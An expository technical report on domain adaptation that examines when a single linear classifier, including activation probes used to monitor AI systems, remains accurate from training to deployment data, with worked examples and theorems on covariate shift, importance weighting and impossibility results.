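# Whether one linear classifier can stay accurate on both training and deployment data

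## What the shared-classifier assumption says and why deployment tests it

Supervised machine learning fits a rule to labelled examples and applies it to new cases. The new cases often come from a different probability distribution than the examples, although textbook theory assumes that the two are the same. For example, the new images may come from a different camera model, the new customers may live in another country, or spammers may have changed their wording since engineers built the filter. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. One of the simplest ideas in the field is that a single rule may be accurate on both distributions. If so, it is enough to learn that rule well where labels are plentiful and apply it where they are missing.

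### Source, target and a linear rule

The *source domain* is the distribution that supplies the labelled training data. The *target domain* is the distribution the system is deployed on, where few or no labels are available. A *linear classifier* takes a list of numbers x describing an input, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by whether the sum, w·x, passes a threshold. Without the threshold, the sum can predict a quantity, such as a star rating. Much of the theory is about predicting quantities, because squared errors are easier to handle than counts of wrong labels.

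The numbers in x are usually features computed from raw data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write a model as f = ω ∘ Φ, where Φ turns the raw input into features and ω turns the features into a prediction. The output of Φ is called the *representation*. In a linear classifier, only ω has to be linear, so Φ may count words or be a neural network with billions of parameters. Whether one linear classifier can be accurate on two domains therefore depends on the representation as well as the domains.

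Developers now use linear classifiers to monitor current AI systems. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest of them computes w·x for the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages over the prompt. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation. The team trained on short prompts, because long ones would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold, and found that existing probe designs performed badly on the long prompts seen in production.

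Such gaps between source and target are normal for monitors of this kind. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), developers can train a probe on tens to hundreds of examples, but those examples are almost always synthetic. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) adds that collecting and checking target labels may be prohibitive. So the source usually differs from the target from the first day of use, and developers may lack the labels they need to measure how much accuracy the probe loses.

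### Three ways for the data to change

A shop might train a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable book reviews, then run it on reviews of kitchen appliances. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) uses this pair of domains, among others. Here x denotes the review and y its label.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, appliance reviews mention leaks and warranties while book reviews mention plots, but a given text would get the same label in either category. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with introducing the idea in 2000.

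Under *label shift*, the class proportions p(y) change while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, buyers might complain about books more often than about toasters but word their complaints the same way. Label shift changes p(y|x). If a phrase is four times as common in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones, a review containing it has an 80% probability of being unfavourable when half of all reviews are, but only about 31% when a tenth are. Correcting for the shift is easy if the new proportions are known. By Bayes' rule, the change adds the same constant to the log-odds of every input, so a classifier that is linear in the log-odds keeps its weights and needs only a new threshold.

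*Concept shift* means that p(y|x) itself changes, and the term usually refers to changes in what the labels or inputs mean. Whether a shift is concept shift depends on the representation as well as the data. For example, "very predictable" is a complaint about a novel but could be praise for an oven, so a classifier that only counts words would need opposite labels for the same input. If the features also record *what* is predictable, the concept shift becomes covariate shift, because "predictable plot" and "predictable oven" are different inputs with stable labels.

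As a rule of thumb, the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats covariate shift as the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

### One vector for both domains

Blitzer and colleagues stated the shared-classifier idea in its cleanest linear form. Their Assumption 1, which they named "Identical Tasks", is that there exists one vector β such that

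E[Y | X, D = d] = β·X for d = source and d = target.

Here D is the domain, and the left side is the average label among inputs with features X. They call this "a stronger version of the covariate shift assumption". It is stronger because the average label must be a linear function of the features, while covariate shift allows any function. It is weaker in one respect, because it fixes only the average, so star ratings could vary more around that average in one domain than in the other. This difference disappears for labels that are either 0 or 1, because the average is then the probability of a 1.

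Read literally, the equation is awkward for such labels because β·X can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. Blitzer and colleagues treat it as an idealisation of the looser *shared-classifier assumption*, which is that one predictor is good on both domains. This assumption neither implies covariate shift nor follows from it. If the chance that a phrase marks a bad review falls from 95% to 70%, p(y|x) changes but the best decision stays the same. The worked example below uses a parabola to show the opposite case, where covariate shift holds exactly but no line fits both domains well.

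The researchers who proposed the assumption concede that it "may seem overly strong", and that in low-dimensional spaces it often is. Their review data had about 100,000 features on average, which were counts of single words and word pairs. They report that a predictor trained on both domains together did nearly as well on this data as one trained on a single domain. High dimension helps because a linear function of many features can fit patterns that a linear function of few features cannot.

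Even if Assumption 1 is true, ordinary training on source data can fail to recover β, because the data determine β only in the directions in which source inputs vary. In an example from Blitzer and colleagues, the phrase "a breeze", as in "a breeze to clean up", is praise in a kitchen review but absent from the book reviews. The true β may well have a large positive weight for the phrase, but least squares on book reviews leaves that weight unspecified, however many reviews there are. Their algorithm estimates it from unlabelled kitchen reviews, with the help of a second assumption.

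### How the idea reached AI safety

The 2016 research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists robustness to distributional change among five problems related to accidents in machine learning systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh materials on factory floors and then uses them in an office. The goal is a system that often performs well on the new distribution and detects when it is performing badly.

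For prediction tasks, the agenda starts with two remedies that both assume covariate shift. The first is to weight each training example by the ratio of its target density to its source density, so that examples typical of the target count for more. The variance of these weights is very large, or infinite, unless the two distributions are close. The second is to use a *well-specified* model family, meaning one that contains the true relation between input and label. A single model is then optimal for both distributions, and the only remaining concern is the error from estimating it with finite data. Here the agenda cites Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, along with work by Lihong Li and colleagues on learners that recognise what they do not know.

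Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, made nearly the same argument with the same two citations in a technical paper that month, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016). The paper calls both assumptions "somewhat stringent" because reweighting can handle only small changes and mis-specified models are common.

Statisticians already knew the reasoning behind the second remedy. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey considers a model that predicts lung cancer from past smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk of a person whose habits stay the same, so a correct model of risk given habits needs no adjustment.

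The safety agenda added that covariate shift is a very strong and untestable assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail with no visible sign. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and its high accuracy on those data would have looked like success.

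### A worked example: a line through a parabola

Let the label be y = x² exactly, with no noise. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs uniform between 1 and 2. The rule linking y to x is the same everywhere, so covariate shift holds perfectly. The model family is the set of straight lines, and error means mean squared error. (Storkey draws a similar picture, a straight line fitted to curved data, to make a point about reweighting.)

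The rest of this report uses three predictors, all called classifiers for consistency. The *source-only classifier* learns only from labelled source data. The *pooled classifier* learns from labelled data from both domains, in equal shares in this example. The *target-trained classifier* learns only from labelled target data, with enough of it to serve as a reference.

The slope of the source-only line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which on [0,1] is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The line must pass through (1/2, 1/3), the means of x and x², so its intercept is −1/6. The same calculation gives the other two lines.

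| Classifier | Best line | Error on source | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | y = x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| Pooled | y = 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Target-trained | y = 3x − 13/6 | 1.34 | 0.0056 |

The *excess error from sharing* is the target error added by using one line for both domains. It equals the pooled classifier's target error minus the target-trained classifier's, here 0.089 − 0.0056, or about 0.083. The *excess error from missing target labels* is the source-only classifier's target error minus the pooled classifier's, here 1.34 − 0.089, or about 1.25. Neither can be negative with unlimited data, but the excess error from sharing can be with small samples, because extra source examples may stabilize an estimate based on few target labels.

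The second error is fifteen times the first. The pooled line is a tolerable compromise, accounting for about 88% of the variance of y on the target, but training on the source doesn't find it. The source-only line does worse on the target than guessing the target average, 7/3, for every input, which would give an error of 0.76. At x = 2, the source-only line predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4. Reweighting the source examples cannot help either, because none of them lie where the target inputs are.

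Adding x² as a second feature makes the model family well specified, because weight 0 on x and weight 1 on x² reproduce the truth. Source data are enough to determine both weights, so both kinds of extra error fall to zero. This is the case meant in the 2016 agenda. The error from finite data remains, and it is not always small. If the labels carry noise of variance σ² and there are n source examples, with n large, least squares adds about 3σ²/n to the error on the source and about 255σ²/n on the target. The correct model therefore needs about 85 times as much source data to be as precise on the target, one unit to the right, as it is on the source.

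Adding a feature also helps only if it is the correct one. Adding x³ instead of x² reduces the source error from 0.0056 to 0.00015, but the target error is still 0.79, worse than guessing the average. The 2016 agenda suggested that very expressive families, such as kernel methods or large neural networks, might overcome mis-specification. They do in the sense that a rich enough family will contain a good shared predictor, but it will also contain many others that fit the source data equally well and make different predictions outside it.

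### Existence, discovery, detection

Three questions have to stay apart, because the answer to one does not settle the next.

Whether a shared classifier exists is a matter of degree, measured by how much error increases when both domains use the same classifier. In the parabola example, the pooled line has sixteen times the target error of the best target line, which is acceptable for some purposes but far too high for others. Measuring the increase requires labels from both domains.

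The extra target error caused by missing target labels measures whether training on source data finds the shared classifier. This extra error can be large because the model family is wrong, as with the parabola, or because a feature that matters never appears in the source data, as with "a breeze".

Unlabelled deployment data can show that the inputs have shifted, but cannot by itself show whether the classifier is still accurate. In the parabola example, every target input exceeds 1 and every source input lies below it, which is a reason for concern. But the inputs would look the same if the labels above 1 followed the source-only line, in which case that line's target error would be zero. Steinhardt and Liang give a more extreme example, in which a classifier learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and the two labels are swapped at test time. The images are unchanged,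 so no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the swap. Estimating accuracy without deployment labels therefore requires an assumption. Steinhardt and Liang assume that the input splits into three parts that are independent of one another given the label. The rate at which predictions from the three parts agree then carries information about accuracy. Their method does not require the best predictor to be the same in both domains, but it still cannot rule out a label swap.

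Covariate shift itself is hard to check even with labels from the target. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that for continuous inputs, any test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time also detects a real difference in p(y|x) at most 5% of the time, whatever the difference and however large the samples. The intuition is that continuous inputs practically never repeat, so a sufficiently jagged p(y|x) shared by both domains could always explain the labels in both samples. A useful test therefore needs further assumptions, such as that p(y|x) varies smoothly.

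Once labels exist, the shared-classifier assumption is much easier to check than one that requires comparing two conditional distributions. Counting a given classifier's mistakes on target examples shows how well it works there. With 400 randomly drawn, correctly labeled target examples, the estimated error rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

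## Theorems under which training on the source is enough

Several theorems give conditions under which a source-only classifier does well on the target. Some require the source to contain every kind of input that the target contains. Others allow new kinds of input, as long as unlabelled target data link them to familiar ones.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the source examples have the right labels but come in the wrong proportions. *Importance weighting*, the first remedy in the 2016 safety agenda, multiplies the loss on each source example by the density ratio

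w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

Write L(x) for a classifier's average loss on inputs equal to x. Because p(y|x) is the same in both domains, so is L(x), and

E_source[w(x)·L(x)] = Σ p_source(x) · [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] · L(x) = Σ p_target(x)·L(x) = E_target[L(x)].

The weighted average of the source losses is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target error, so minimising it is equivalent to training on the target, apart from sampling error. The cancellation requires p_source(x) to be positive wherever p_target(x) is, which rules out cases such as the parabola and the phrase "a breeze".

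Even where the condition holds, the sampling error can be enormous, because the weights average 1 over the source but a few of them may be very large. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, analyzes the case where the source and target are both normally distributed. The variance of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. If the source has standard deviation 1 and the target 10, the most extreme of m source points gets a weight on the order of m^0.99, although all m weights should add up to about m. One or two points then determine which classifier is chosen. In a two-dimensional simulation, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly when the source was 0.75 times as spread out as the target. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

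Many small shifts can do as much damage as one large one. Suppose 100 independent, normally distributed features each have variance 1 in both domains and a mean 0.3 higher in the target. For a single feature, the average squared weight is e^0.09, or about 1.09, which is harmless. For all 100 features together, these averages multiply to e^9, or about 8,100. As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples estimate an average about as precisely as n divided by the average squared weight, so a million source examples would be about as useful as 120 target examples.

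The developer also has to estimate w(x), usually from unlabelled samples of both domains. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) covers density ratios that have no upper limit, which occur even between two normal distributions with the same spread and different means.

### Correct models do not need the weights

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with enough data, the density ratio is the best weight for training examples if the model family is misspecified, but equal weights are best if it is well specified.

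A model that predicts βx, with a single weight β, illustrates both halves of the result. Let x be 1 or 2. In the source, 90% of inputs are 1s, and in the target, 90% are 2s, so the importance weights are 1/9 for x = 1 and 9 for x = 2. In the misspecified case, let the true label be 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2, so no β fits both. In the well-specified case, let the label be βx plus noise of variance σ², with a large number n of source examples.

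| Extra squared error on the target | Equal weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified model, unlimited data | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Well-specified model, n noisy examples | 2.8σ²/n | 8.8σ²/n |

With the misspecified model, equal weights give β = 1.15, which suits the 1s, while importance weights give 1.49, which suits the 2s. With the well-specified model, both methods converge to the true β, but importance weighting needs about three times as much data for the same precision because it gives nine tenths of the examples almost no weight.

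Shimodaira found that, for moderately sized samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and w(x). Raising w(x) to a power between 0 and 1 can produce such weights, as in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026). A power of ½ would turn the weight of 9 into 3. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The power can't be chosen by ordinary cross-validation on source data, because that estimates the source error.

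In the slides for *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives a short proof that weighting training examples equally is safe for a well-specified model. At any input x, the true parameter value θ* gives the label the highest average log-probability, because the shortfall of any other θ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Since θ* is best at every x, it is also best on average over any input distribution. If the model is misspecified, the best θ differs from one x to another, so the best θ overall depends on the input distribution.

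Shimodaira compared equal weights only with other weightings, and only for very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both limits. They proved that for a broad class of well-specified models, no method that learns from source data can beat plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, once n passes a threshold. Up to constants and a logarithm, the extra target error is

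Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. I_S⁻¹ reflects how imprecisely the source data determine each parameter, and I_T reflects how much an error in that parameter increases the loss on the target. In linear regression with unit noise, these matrices are the averages of xxᵀ in each domain. The factor of 85 for the correctly specified parabola is a ratio of two such traces.

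In the example with 100 slightly shifted features, the trace in the formula is 109, compared with 100 without any shift. So if the relation between features and label is linear, this shift raises the error of unweighted regression by about 9%. Weighting is far more wasteful here, because it reduces the effective sample size from a million examples to 120.

Unlabelled target inputs can still be useful when data are limited. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) uses them to decide which coefficients to shrink. Ridge regression, the standard way to shrink coefficients, shrinks most in directions where the source inputs vary little. The paper's estimator shrinks most where the *target* inputs vary little, because errors there hardly affect target predictions. If the source and target covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, the estimator's worst-case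 error is at most 1.25 times the lowest any method can reach.

### Almost correct models

Ge and colleagues defend the well-specified setting by arguing that modern models are so expressive that they nearly contain the truth. Their theorem covers models with a fixed number of parameters, and they note that other researchers have proved unweighted fitting suboptimal for some kernel methods. But even a model that nearly contains the truth can fail badly. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, assume that some predictor in the family is within ε of the true average label at every input. This is a strong form of the shared-classifier assumption, since such a predictor has a squared error of at most ε² on any target. They show that least squares can still have a target error of about Cε², where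 C is the largest density ratio, even with unlimited source data.

Their construction uses a family of only two predictors. Let ε be 0.1, and let all target inputs fall in a region that contains 4% of the source inputs, so that C is 25. The good predictor is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 in both domains. The bad predictor is exact on 96% of the source inputs and off by just under 0.5 in the remaining region. Its squared error is just under 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 on the source but nearly 0.25 on the target. Least squares on the source selects the bad predictor because its source error is negligibly lower, even though the good predictor has low error in both domains.

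Importance weighting would pick the good predictor, but it would use only 4% of the data and requires target inputs. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which requires no target inputs. It compares predictors in pairs, using only source inputs where the two predictions differ by at least some threshold, such as 3ε. It then selects the predictor whose error exceeds that of its best competitor by the least in these comparisons. In the example, the two predictors differ by only 0.1 on the 96%, so the method ignores those inputs and selects the good predictor based on the remaining 4%. In general, the method's target error is at most 17ε² plus a term that vanishes as n grows, however large C is. Amortila and colleagues write that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, so for now their result mainly proves that source data contain enough information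 to avoid the failure.

### A bound that allows the labels to change

All of these results assume covariate shift. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a theorem without that assumption, for a family H of classifiers that output 0 or 1. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on source and target, and let dis_S(h, h′) and dis_T(h, h′) be the shares of source and target inputs on which h and h′ disagree. The theorem uses two further quantities.

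The *divergence* d is twice the largest gap between dis_S(h, h′) and dis_T(h, h′) over all pairs in H. It ranges from 0 to 2 and involves no labels. The *joint error* λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) that any single classifier in H achieves. Write h* for the classifier that achieves it. Then every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice, with h* as the intermediate point:

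1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or h and h* disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + ½d.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong there. So dis_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Putting the three together gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

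For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 4 percentage points and λ is 6%, then the target error is at most 15%. The source error can be measured from source labels, and the divergence from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that a simpler version of the divergence can be computed from how well the best classifier in the family separates source inputs from target inputs.

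The bound is looser in high dimensions. When the divergence is estimated from m unlabelled inputs per domain, the theorem adds a margin of 4√[(2V·ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m], where δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, V is the number of features plus one. With the roughly 100,000 word features in the review data of Blitzer and colleagues, the margin alone stays above 100% until m reaches about 60 million. Their smallest product category had about 6,000 reviews. At that scale, the bound helps show which quantities matter but gives no usable error estimate.

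### What the joint error measures

λ includes error that no classifier could avoid, as well as any error added by using one classifier for both domains. Suppose that source and target are identical and that annotators mislabel a random 20% of examples. The best possible classifier then has an error of 20% on each domain, so λ is 40%. The divergence is zero, and the bound on that classifier's target error is 20% + 0 + 40% = 60%, three times the true value. The error added by using one classifier is λ minus the lowest source error and the lowest target error that two separate classifiers could reach, which here is 40% − 20% − 20% = 0.

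Ben-David and colleagues write that when λ is large, there is no hope of finding a good target classifier by training only on the source. This is right if "good" means a low error rate, but in the mislabelling example the source-only classifier is as good as any trained on the target. A small λ is easier to interpret, because the joint classifier's target error cannot exceed λ, and so the excess error from sharing cannot either.

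Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, had already criticised an earlier version of the bound for counting the difficulty of the task up to three times, which can make it vacuous even when error rates are moderate. Their alternative uses the best source classifier h_S and the best target classifier h_T in place of h*:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + dis_S(h, h_S) + dis_S(h_S, h_T) + ½d.

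For the mislabelled data this gives exactly 20%. Neither bound is always tighter, because h_S and h_T may disagree widely even if a third classifier is nearly as good as h_S on the source and nearly as good as h_T on the target.

Like λ, the terms that involve h_T are unknown without target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the known bounds, and about two thirds of the entries contain a term that cannot be estimated from the available data.

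Assumption 1 of Blitzer and colleagues, that the average label is β·X in both domains, neither implies a small λ nor follows from one. If the assumption holds and β·X always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, every label is close to a coin toss, so the best classifier errs at least 40% of the time on each domain and λ is at least 80%. Conversely, suppose the label is 1 exactly when some continuous feature is positive. One threshold then classifies both domains perfectly, so λ is 0, but the average label jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing linearly, which violates Assumption 1.

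### Coupling new features to old ones

The Ben-David bound is useless when the vocabulary differs enough between domains. Suppose a linear classifier can use words such as "dishwasher" and "countertop" to tell nearly all kitchen reviews from book reviews. It then disagrees with a classifier that always answers "book" on almost every kitchen review and almost no book review. Half the divergence is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows any target error. Importance weighting also fails, because too few source reviews resemble the target reviews.

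Book reviews don't determine the weight of a phrase that appears only in kitchen reviews, so Blitzer and colleagues add a second assumption. They assume that each domain has a projection, a linear map onto a smaller subspace, that keeps everything relevant to the average label. With Π_s as the source projection and Π_t as the target projection, the average label is then a linear function of Π_s x in the source and of Π_t x in the target. They also assume that unlabelled data are enough to find both projections.

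The algorithm, which they call *coupled*, goes as follows:

1. Split the features into two groups, or "views". For reviews, the split is random.
2. In each view, choose k representative features. Blitzer and colleagues used k = 1,000.
3. From the unlabelled data of one domain, compute how strongly each feature in one view correlates with the representative features in the other.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of this table of correlations and keep its leading directions. They define the projection for that domain. For reviews, the representation had 100 dimensions.
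5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other domain.
6. On the labelled source data, fit a linear predictor w_t·Π_t x + w_s·Π_s[x]_s, where [x]_s is the part of x made up of features that only the source has. Then apply it to the target.

Phrases that appear with the same words end up in the same directions. In kitchen reviews, "a breeze" may appear near "excellent" and "highly recommended", which book reviewers also use. A weight learned on book reviews for the shared direction therefore also applies to "a breeze".

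A toy version with three phrases, adapted from a diagram of theirs, shows the arithmetic. "Fascinating" occurs only in book reviews, "works well" only in kitchen reviews, and "don't buy" in both. Suppose the unlabelled kitchen reviews yield a projection onto the single direction

z = 0.8·(works well) − 0.6·(don't buy),

where each phrase counts 1 if present and 0 if absent. Labels are star ratings relative to the average. In the labelled book reviews, "don't buy" lowers the rating by 1.8 stars. There z = −0.6, so the weight on z must be 3. A kitchen review with "works well" has z = 0.8, and the predictor therefore rates it 2.4 stars above average, although no labelled review ever contained the phrase. The unlabelled reviews supply the ratio between the two phrases, and the labelled book reviews supply the scale.

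"Fascinating" also needs a weight, even though no kitchen reviewer uses it. If the predictor left the word out, its effect on book ratings could distort the weight of any shared phrase that tends to appear with it. This is why the algorithm includes the second term, w_s·Π_s[x]_s.

By the soundness lemma, some choice of weights makes this form of predictor exactly correct in both domains. For a target input, the first term is correct by the projection assumption, and the second is zero because the input has no source-only features. For a source input, Π_t removes the source-only features, so the first term depends only on the shared ones. It computes their contribution correctly because, by Assumption 1, the source and target predictors agree on shared features. The second term adds the contribution of the source-only features.

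Under Theorem 4, on "perfect transfer", any weights that are optimal on the source are also optimal on the target if every direction that Π_t keeps can be reached from shared features alone. In the toy example, the condition holds because "don't buy" is enough to move z. It would fail if the kitchen ratings also depended on a second direction made up only of kitchen phrases, because a classifier could not learn that direction's weight from book reviews. The theorem does not depend on the divergence, so transfer can be perfect even between domains that a classifier can tell apart without error.

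Theorem 5 gives the price in data. Choose coordinates in which the projected target inputs have the identity matrix as their covariance, and let μ₁, μ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the average of (Π_t x)(Π_t x)ᵀ over the training inputs. (Blitzer and colleagues write λ for the eigenvalues, which have nothing to do with the joint error.) Each μ measures how much the training inputs vary in a direction compared with the target inputs. If the labels have a variance of at most 1 around their average, the expected extra squared error on the target satisfies

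extra error ≤ (1/n) · Σ 1/μᵢ.

This is because least squares estimates the coefficient in direction i with a variance of at most 1/(nμᵢ), and in these coordinates the extra target error is the sum of the squared coefficient errors. The sum is also the linear-regression form of the trace that Ge and colleagues later proved optimal. No term for the distance between the domains remains as n grows.

In the toy example, suppose that half of the kitchen reviews contain "works well" and the other half "don't buy". The average of z² in the target is then ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.5. Suppose also that "don't buy" appears in 5% of book reviews, never together with "fascinating". The average of z² in the source is 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018, so μ is 0.036 and the bound is about 28/n. With 2,000 labelled book reviews, the extra error is at most 0.014 squared stars. If only one book review in a thousand contains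 "don't buy", the bound rises to about 1,390/n, or 0.69 squared stars with 2,000 reviews. Perfect transfer is still possible in principle, but it depends on the two reviews that contain "don't buy". A modest number of labelled kitchen reviews would fix this, because they vary strongly in the direction that the book reviews barely cover.

The projection is the weak point. If "works well" mostly appeared in complaints, as in "nothing works well", while the correlations still linked it to praise, the algorithm would give it a large weight with the wrong sign, and source accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

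### Pretrained features

Neural networks now learn most of this coupling during pretraining on unlabelled data. The form of pretraining with the clearest theory is *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give similar features to "positive pairs", such as two altered versions of the same image, while keeping the features as a whole spread out. A classifier that uses these features to separate photos of dogs from photos of cats often also works on sketches, even though photos and sketches have quite different features. In *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) call this *linear transferability* and prove that it occurs under certain conditions.

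Transferring a linear classifier from one domain to another requires more than linear separability. Four well-separated clusters (photo dogs, photo cats, sketch dogs and sketch cats) could lie anywhere relative to one another, so the line that separates the two photo clusters might cut through both sketch clusters. For the classifier to transfer, the direction from dog to cat must be roughly the same in both domains.

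HaoChen and colleagues describe the unlabelled data as a graph in which the weight between two images is the probability that they form a positive pair. Nearly all of the weight lies within clusters. Their main condition is that, in the small remainder between clusters, sketch dogs have more weight to photo dogs than to photo cats by a constant factor (8 is enough), and sketch cats have more to photo cats than to photo dogs by the same factor. The weight to the right class must also not be too small compared with α², where α is the largest share of weight that leaves any cluster. Source and target need not overlap, and the density ratio may be infinite.

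This condition is less demanding than the one in earlier work on a related method, which required sketch dogs to be closer to photo dogs than photo dogs are to photo cats. That requirement cannot explain the results of Shen and colleagues (2022). On the same kind of data, they found transfer from photos to sketches when the task was to tell dogs from cats, and from dogs to cats when the task was to tell photos from sketches. The condition of HaoChen and colleagues is compatible with both results because it only compares links that change the domain alone with links that change both the domain and the class.

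Their classifier averages the source features of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average has the largest inner product with the input's features. In an idealised case where inner products between features reproduce the graph exactly, the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" is proportional to an image's links to photos of dogs minus its links to photos of cats. If a sketch of a dog has 1% of its links to photos of dogs and 0.1% to photos of cats, the classifier labels it "dog", even though about 99% of its links go to neither.

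Real features have too few dimensions to reproduce the graph, and the approximation error can swamp such faint links. HaoChen and colleagues therefore multiply the class averages by the covariance matrix of the features, t − 1 times. The score then depends approximately on where a random walk of t steps from the image ends up. More steps suppress the approximation error, but too many mix the clusters until the difference between classes disappears. With a suitable t, the target error is at most on the order of

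r/(α²γ⁴) · exp(−c·ργ²/α²),

where r is the number of classes, γ measures how well connected each cluster is internally, ρ is the smallest share of links from any target image to its own class in the source, and c is a constant. The error is small when ργ² is much larger than α².

They tested the classifier on Living-17 and Entity-30, two image datasets whose source and target contain different subpopulations of the same classes. The network had been pretrained on unlabelled images from both domains. The table gives accuracy on the target.

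| Classifier trained on source labels | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages with one covariance step (t = 2) | 72.0% | 65.1% |

All three rows use the same features and source labels, so the features supported a linear classifier at least 17 percentage points better on the target than the one standard training found. Choosing between the probe and the plain class averages by source accuracy would have selected the probe, which did much worse on the target.

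A developer without target labels has to assume that the condition on the graph holds, because checking it requires knowing which target images belong to which class. The theorem also assumes that the network was pretrained on unlabelled data from both domains, so it does not cover a linear probe on a network that was never trained on inputs like those of the target.

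## Theorems that show what a shared classifier cannot guarantee

Each theorem in the previous section assumes more than the existence of a shared classifier. Importance weighting also needs overlap between the domains, and the coupled algorithm of Blitzer and colleagues needs projections that keep all information relevant to the label. Several impossibility theorems show that without some extra assumption linking the domains, no algorithm can reliably use source labels and unlabelled target inputs to find a classifier that is accurate on both domains, even if one exists.

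### The same data with opposite answers

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs two problems that a learner cannot tell apart. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each classifier is a threshold, the simplest kind of linear classifier, which outputs 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. A parameter ε, here 0.1, sets the size of the regions in the construction.

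In both problems, source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1. Every target label is 1 in the first problem (Example 7 in the paper) and 0 in the second (Example 8).

No threshold fits the source perfectly. A cut-off at 0.7 is wrong only on inputs above 0.9, for a source error of 10%, while a cut-off at 1 is wrong on inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, for a source error of 20%. Training on the source therefore gives the cut-off at 0.7, which predicts 0 on every target input. Reweighting the source to resemble the target gives no weight to examples below 0.9. The remaining source examples all have label 1, so the reweighted classifier predicts 1 on every target input.

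| | Example 7: target labels all 1 | Example 8: target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error λ | 20% | 10% |
| Target error of the source-only threshold | 100% | 0% |
| Target error after reweighting | 0% | 100% |

A fairly good shared classifier exists in both problems. In Example 7 it predicts 1 everywhere, and a developer with labels from both domains would find it. Sharing a classifier therefore causes no excess error in that example, while missing target labels cause 100 percentage points of it.

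Importance weighting works in Example 7 because covariate shift holds there. Covariate shift fails in Example 8, where an input such as 0.95 has label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The source examples and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both problems, so a developer cannot use them to decide which method to use. The bound from the previous section, source error plus half the divergence plus λ, doesn't help either, because half the divergence is 90% and the bound on the source-only threshold's target error exceeds 100% in both problems.

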